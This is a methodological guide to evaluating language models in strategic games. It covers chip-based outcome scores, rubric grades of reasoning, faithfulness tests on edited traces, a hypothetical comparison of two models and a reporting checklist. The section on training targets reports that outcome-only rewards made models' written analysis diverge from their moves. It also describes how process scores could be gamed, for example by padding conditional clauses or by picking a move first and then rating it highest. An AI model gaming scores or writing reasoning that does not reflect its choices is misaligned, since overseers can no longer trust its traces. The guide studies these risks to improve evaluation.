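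For a game, the three scores could be whether the model won, whether it kept to the rules and whether the log shows that it chose all its own moves. The evaluator has to multiply them for each match, because the average of each score doesn't show how often a model won and met the process standard in the same match. If a model wins 80% of its matches and meets the process standard in 50%, it could have done both in anywhere from 30% to 50% of them. For a model that wins 60% and meets the standard in 75%, the range is 35% to 60%, so either model could be ahead.

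Gates are best kept for violations that an evaluator can identify reliably, such as breaking the rules. A gate based on rubric grades would reject good moves by models that write very little or whose reasoning is hidden.

### GENSTRAT's link between grades and chips

Instead of combining the scores, an evaluator can ask whether better reasoning goes with better results. Shadarevian and colleagues did this with the graded moves from GENSTRAT. They took the player's final chip margin in the match as the result of each move. For the private-information grade, a simplified version of their regression is

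margin = m + b × grade + c × (grade × H) + d × H + noise

Here m is a separate constant for each model, and H is 1 if the game is in the top third for private information and 0 otherwise. One more rubric point is associated with b more chips when H is 0 and b + c more when H is 1. The full regression has similar terms for the other grades. For planning depth, it compares the third of games with the highest temporal contingency to the rest.

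| Grade | Extra chips per rubric point, top third against all other games | Same, allowing for the number of situations in the game | Top third against bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | +1.15 (standard error 0.38) | +1.06 | +0.59 (0.20) |
| Planning depth | +0.93 (0.34) | +0.71 | +0.69 (0.18) |
| Opponent modelling | No link | – | +0.08 (0.21) |

The figure of 1.15 is the difference between high-information and ordinary games in how much the chip margin changes with each rubric point. For example, if a rubric point were associated with a margin 0.20 chips lower in ordinary games, it would be associated with a margin 0.95 chips higher in high-information games. Each chip taken from the opponent changes the margin by two, so 1.15 corresponds to taking about 0.6 more chips. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.4 to 1.9 for private information and 0.3 to 1.6 for planning.

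The pattern was the same under judges from three model families, but it depends on how the games are grouped. When Shadarevian and colleagues grouped the games by the rougher difficulty measures they had used to select them, the estimates fell to 0.69 and 0.40, and neither was significant. A new set of games, with the grouping fixed in advance, would be a stronger test.

These results are associations, as Shadarevian and colleagues say. The constant for each model rules out one obvious explanation, that strong models both write better and win more, but it doesn't account for the effect of the cards. Suppose a model with a strong hand works out its chance of winning, which earns a grade of 2, and wins four chips on average. With a weak hand it writes "weak, so I fold", which earns a 1, and loses two chips on average. The regression would estimate a gain of six chips per rubric point even if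 the writing had no effect on play. This bias would be largest in games where a player's own cards matter most, which is where the researchers found the link. Stakes could also contribute, because the same advantage is worth more chips in a game with larger pots.

The tournament data would allow a better comparison. On 25,489 occasions, two or more models received identical prompts, with the same cards and the same betting so far. An evaluator could check whether the model with the higher grade for its reasoning also chose the move with the lower regret. Differences in cards couldn't explain the result, but the model with the higher grade might still play better for other reasons. To show that the reasoning itself helps, an evaluator would have to change it, for example by asking a model to calculate its chance of winning in a randomly chosen half of the deals it plays.

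Thinking about opponents may still be useful, despite the result for opponent modelling. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.5 chips, so a moderate link is possible, and a single deal gives a player little chance to learn about an opponent.

### Does the process score add anything?

A process score takes time and money to collect, so it should show something that match results don't. The most direct test is whether it helps predict play in new games.

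GENSTRAT's leaderboard passed this test, but Shadarevian and colleagues haven't reported the same test for the rubric grades. An evaluator could run it for them by calculating both scores on one set of games, committing to an analysis, and then having the models play a second set.

Suppose results on the old games have a correlation of 0.80 with results on the new ones. The process score has a correlation of 0.70 with the new results and 0.75 with the old ones. The partial correlation, which measures what the process score adds, is

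(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.75²)) = 0.25

Most of the apparently strong correlation of 0.70 came from information already in the old results. With twelve models, the 95% interval for the remaining correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. Distinguishing 0.25 from zero would take around 60 models, more than most evaluations include. Predicting single matches instead of whole rankings would provide more data, as long as the analysis accounts for the dependence between matches by the same model.

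A process score should also do better than a simple baseline. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this in a bluffing game, in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may be challenged. They fitted λ, the precision parameter from quantal response models. But predicting that each language model would bluff at its usual rate worked at least as well as every equilibrium and λ-based model they tried. They now treat λ as a summary of behaviour rather than a measure of rationality.

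A reasoning score may reflect the length of the trace, so an evaluator should check whether the score still predicts results after controlling for length. Longer traces can accompany better or worse results. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, a small chess model found the best move 86% of the time when its trace had 256 to 512 tokens, but only 27% of the time when it had more than 1,024. Harder positions probably produced longer traces, which would explain at least part of the difference.

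In GENSTRAT, Llama 3.3 70B did worse in games with more possible situations, by 0.51 chips for each standard deviation increase in that number. Those games also have longer rulebooks. When Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for rulebook length, the figure fell to 0.20, so part of the model's apparent difficulty with complicated games came from the longer rulebooks.

Controlling for general ability works the same way. If a planning grade no longer predicts anything once the evaluator controls for a general ranking such as LMArena, the grade may measure only general ability, which the ranking already measures at less expense.

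Finally, the score should be repeatable. Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much each model's strength varies between similar games. When they split the deals randomly into two halves and calculated this measure on each, the two rankings of nine models had a correlation of only 0.57. Llama and Qwen 3.5 came first and second both times, but the data couldn't separate most of the others. An evaluator can test the repeatability of rubric grades in the same way, by splitting the traces into two halves and comparing the results.

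### When the score becomes a training target

A score that describes a model's behaviour well may stop doing so once developers train the model to raise it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* studied the effects of training models on chess puzzles, in which they had to find the best move from an average of 27 legal moves.

The researchers first trained two models, each with about eight billion parameters, on 10,000 example traces. Each trace compared three candidate moves, gave a win rate for each and predicted how play would continue. The researchers then trained one version of each model further, rewarding only good moves. They also rewarded another version for correct statements in its trace, a method they call "process supervision". A program checked these statements against the chess engine Stockfish.

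| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rates | Final move had the highest claimed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards for moves and statements | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewards for moves | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
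| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewards for moves and statements | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama-based model chose a move that its own analysis didn't rate highest. The Qwen model's analysis covered fewer different moves, an average of 1.65, down from 2.20, and often listed the same move again. Process supervision reached the same accuracy with far better analysis. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have rated the two kinds of training equally.

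A test on school mathematics with a much smaller model gave a similar result. Both kinds of training reached 76% accuracy, but 90.5% of the arithmetic steps were correct with process supervision and 65.8% without it.

These figures are strong evidence that training on results alone can damage written reasoning. They are weaker evidence that process supervision produces better thinking, because the training rewarded accurate win rates and the test then measured them. A model could also get a perfect consistency score without comparing moves, by choosing a move first and then assigning it the highest win rate.

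The researchers also had three LLM judges grade traces from models with equal accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Qwen model trained with process supervision scored 3.42, and the one trained on results alone scored 2.58. For the Llama-based model, the scores were 3.27 and 2.27. But in this comparison, the models trained on results alone had never seen the example traces, so some of the gap, especially in clarity and fluency, may come from the examples' tidy format.

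Human ratings provide some evidence that rewards for reasoning can do more than raise an automatic judge's scores. When Feng and colleagues left out the reward for reasoning that develops over several turns, experts gave the model 3.82 out of 5 for abstract reasoning but only 3.36 for development. The full version scored higher on both.

Some process scores would be easy to exploit in training. A model could raise its GENSTRAT planning grade by adding "if" clauses, or its AdvGameBench score by never revising a failed plan. Evaluators should therefore keep some measures and games private and ask developers what they trained on. Scores based on regret in new games, or on forecasts of what known programs will do, are harder to improve through wording alone.

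The chess training also gave more weight to whichever kind of statement the model got wrong most often. That makes sense in training, but if a benchmark's weights changed, its scores would not be comparable over time.

### Why one protocol can't fit every game

The 2024 survey called for a unified benchmark that covers both results and reasoning. This is difficult partly because games have different payoffs, and the results depend on how those payoffs are put on one scale. In GENSTRAT, the gap between the best and worst models is 1.7 times as wide on the hardest games as on the full set when measured in chips, but only 1.12 times as wide when divided by how much payoffs varied in the tournament. Fitted parameters also depend on the payoff scale. If an experimenter expresses payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ becomes a hundred times smaller even though the player's choices are the same.

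Rubrics are also hard to transfer between games. Counting "if" statements about later turns makes some sense in a card game with several rounds, but none in a game where all players move once, at the same time. Checking statements about a chess position requires an engine, and most negotiations have no equivalent.

Unequal access to models' reasoning is another obstacle, because it limits both rubric grades and faithfulness tests.

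Even when a method exists, money and time limit what evaluators can do. A poker match in Game Arena costs $35.51 on average. The GENSTRAT tournament had about 194,000 moves. One person spending five minutes on each move would need around 16,000 hours to grade them all, so graders have to rely on samples and LLM judges.

For these reasons, evaluators are more likely to agree on a procedure and a format for reports than on one score.

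### The steps of a protocol

1. Write down the decision that the evaluation should inform. Set any gates and weights before seeing results.
2. Choose games and opponents that resemble the intended use. Hold back some of each for a final test.
3. Fix the model versions, reasoning budgets, memory rules and reply limits, and decide how the harness will handle unreadable answers.
4. Choose one main outcome score and a few process scores. For each, state what it assumes about the opponent.
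5. Run a pilot. Read the raw replies, count the moves that the harness replaced, and have two people grade a sample of traces to test the rubric and the judge.
6. Play paired deals, and log every prompt, reply, chosen move and executed move.
7. Mark invalid moves and rule-breaking matches, then apply the gates.
8. Calculate the outcome score with its interval, both overall and against each opponent.
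9. Score the moves, forecasts and traces. Hide the models' names and the results from the graders.
10. Test whether the traces explain the moves.
11. Write down predictions for the games that were held back, then play them.
12. Report the scores side by side and investigate any disagreement before calculating a composite.

### Two models that disagree

Suppose a company is considering two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, to bid for advertising space against unfamiliar rivals. The evaluator picks 20 generated games with betting and auctions, and four programs as opponents. The company decides in advance to reject any model that breaks the rules and to prioritize performance against new rivals.

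In the pilot, the harness replaces 4% of Birch's moves because a limit on reply length cuts off its answers. The evaluator raises the limit for both models and starts again. Each model then plays 400 paired deals, or 800 matches, with the same cards and against the same opponents as the other model.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per game, all four opponents | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Chips per game, against the program that folds most | +2.40 | +0.50 |
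| Chips per game, against the other three | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Regret per move in solved games, against equilibrium play | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Squared error of forecasts | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Planning grade, 0 to 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Change in moves after editing the trace, in percentage points | 5 | 46 |
| Matches with broken rules | 0 | 0 |

Alder wins more chips, but Birch does better on every process score. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3 chips per pair, the 95% interval for Alder's lead of 0.40 runs from 0.11 to 0.69, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Both models pass the gate, although a model with no violations in 800 matches could still have a true violation rate of up to about 0.4%.

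Alder's lead comes entirely from its results against one program, and the forecasts help to explain why. Before betting, each model had to estimate how often its opponent would fold. Alder's estimate was always about 70% and Birch's about 50%. One program actually folds 75% of the time and the other three fold 45%.

A bluff the size of the pot breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. On average, it gains half a pot against the program that folds 75% of the time and loses a tenth of a pot against each of the other three. Alder bluffs often because it predicts that every opponent will fold, which happens to work very well against one of them. It hasn't identified that opponent, since it makes the same forecast for all four.

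The planning grades alone would be weak evidence against Alder, which may write less. The edited traces are more informative. When the evaluator changed a key number in Birch's trace, Birch changed its move in 58% of trials, compared with 12% after a harmless paraphrase. For Alder, the figures were 17% and 12%. Birch's written calculations clearly affect its moves, while Alder's appear to have little influence, so a supervisor could learn more from reading Birch's traces.

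The match results suggest that Alder will stay ahead on new games, but the process scores suggest that its lead will disappear when no opponent folds too often. The evaluator tests these predictions by having both models play 600 more paired deals, using the games and programs held back earlier. Alder earns 0.10 chips a game and Birch earns 0.35. With the same standard deviation as before, the interval for Birch's lead runs from 0.01 to 0.49.

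Birch is the better choice for this company, though its advantage is uncertain. Alder would be better for a company that expected to face mostly opponents like the one that folds too often. Showing that these process scores predict performance in general would require the same test on a much larger group of models, because Alder and Birch may differ in many other ways.

### What to report

Many errors in published evaluations would be easier to find if reports included more detail. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first compared models' bluffing with an equilibrium rate of 0.340, which came from a simplified game with different payoffs. They then solved the game the models had played and changed the rate to two thirds, which covers only rounds in which a player's secret number is 3 or lower. Over all rounds the rate is one third, close to the original 0.340, so a reader who doesn't know which rounds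 count could easily compare the wrong numbers.

The wording of a game's description can matter just as much. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 0.08 to at least 0.65, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. Reporting only one version would have made the two models look either very different or much alike.

A complete report should include:

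- the purpose of the evaluation, and the gates and weights, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- the exact model versions, reasoning budgets, memory rules and harness version
- the full prompts, and the results for any alternative wording
- the games, their seeds and the list of opponents
- the main outcome score with its unit and interval, and the results against each opponent
- the assumed opponent behind every regret figure, and the code that calculated any equilibrium
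- the number of unreadable, replaced and timed-out moves for each model, with a marker on each affected move in the published log
- the number of rule-breaking matches and how the evaluator scored them
- the kind of reasoning text that graders saw, how many traces they graded and how well they agreed
- the faithfulness tests for each model, including those that were impossible because the developer hides the reasoning
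- the predictions for new games and how they turned out
- any known use of the games or scores in training
- the formula for any composite, its components and the weight at which the leader changes
- the cost of the matches and the grading
- a list of corrections made after publication
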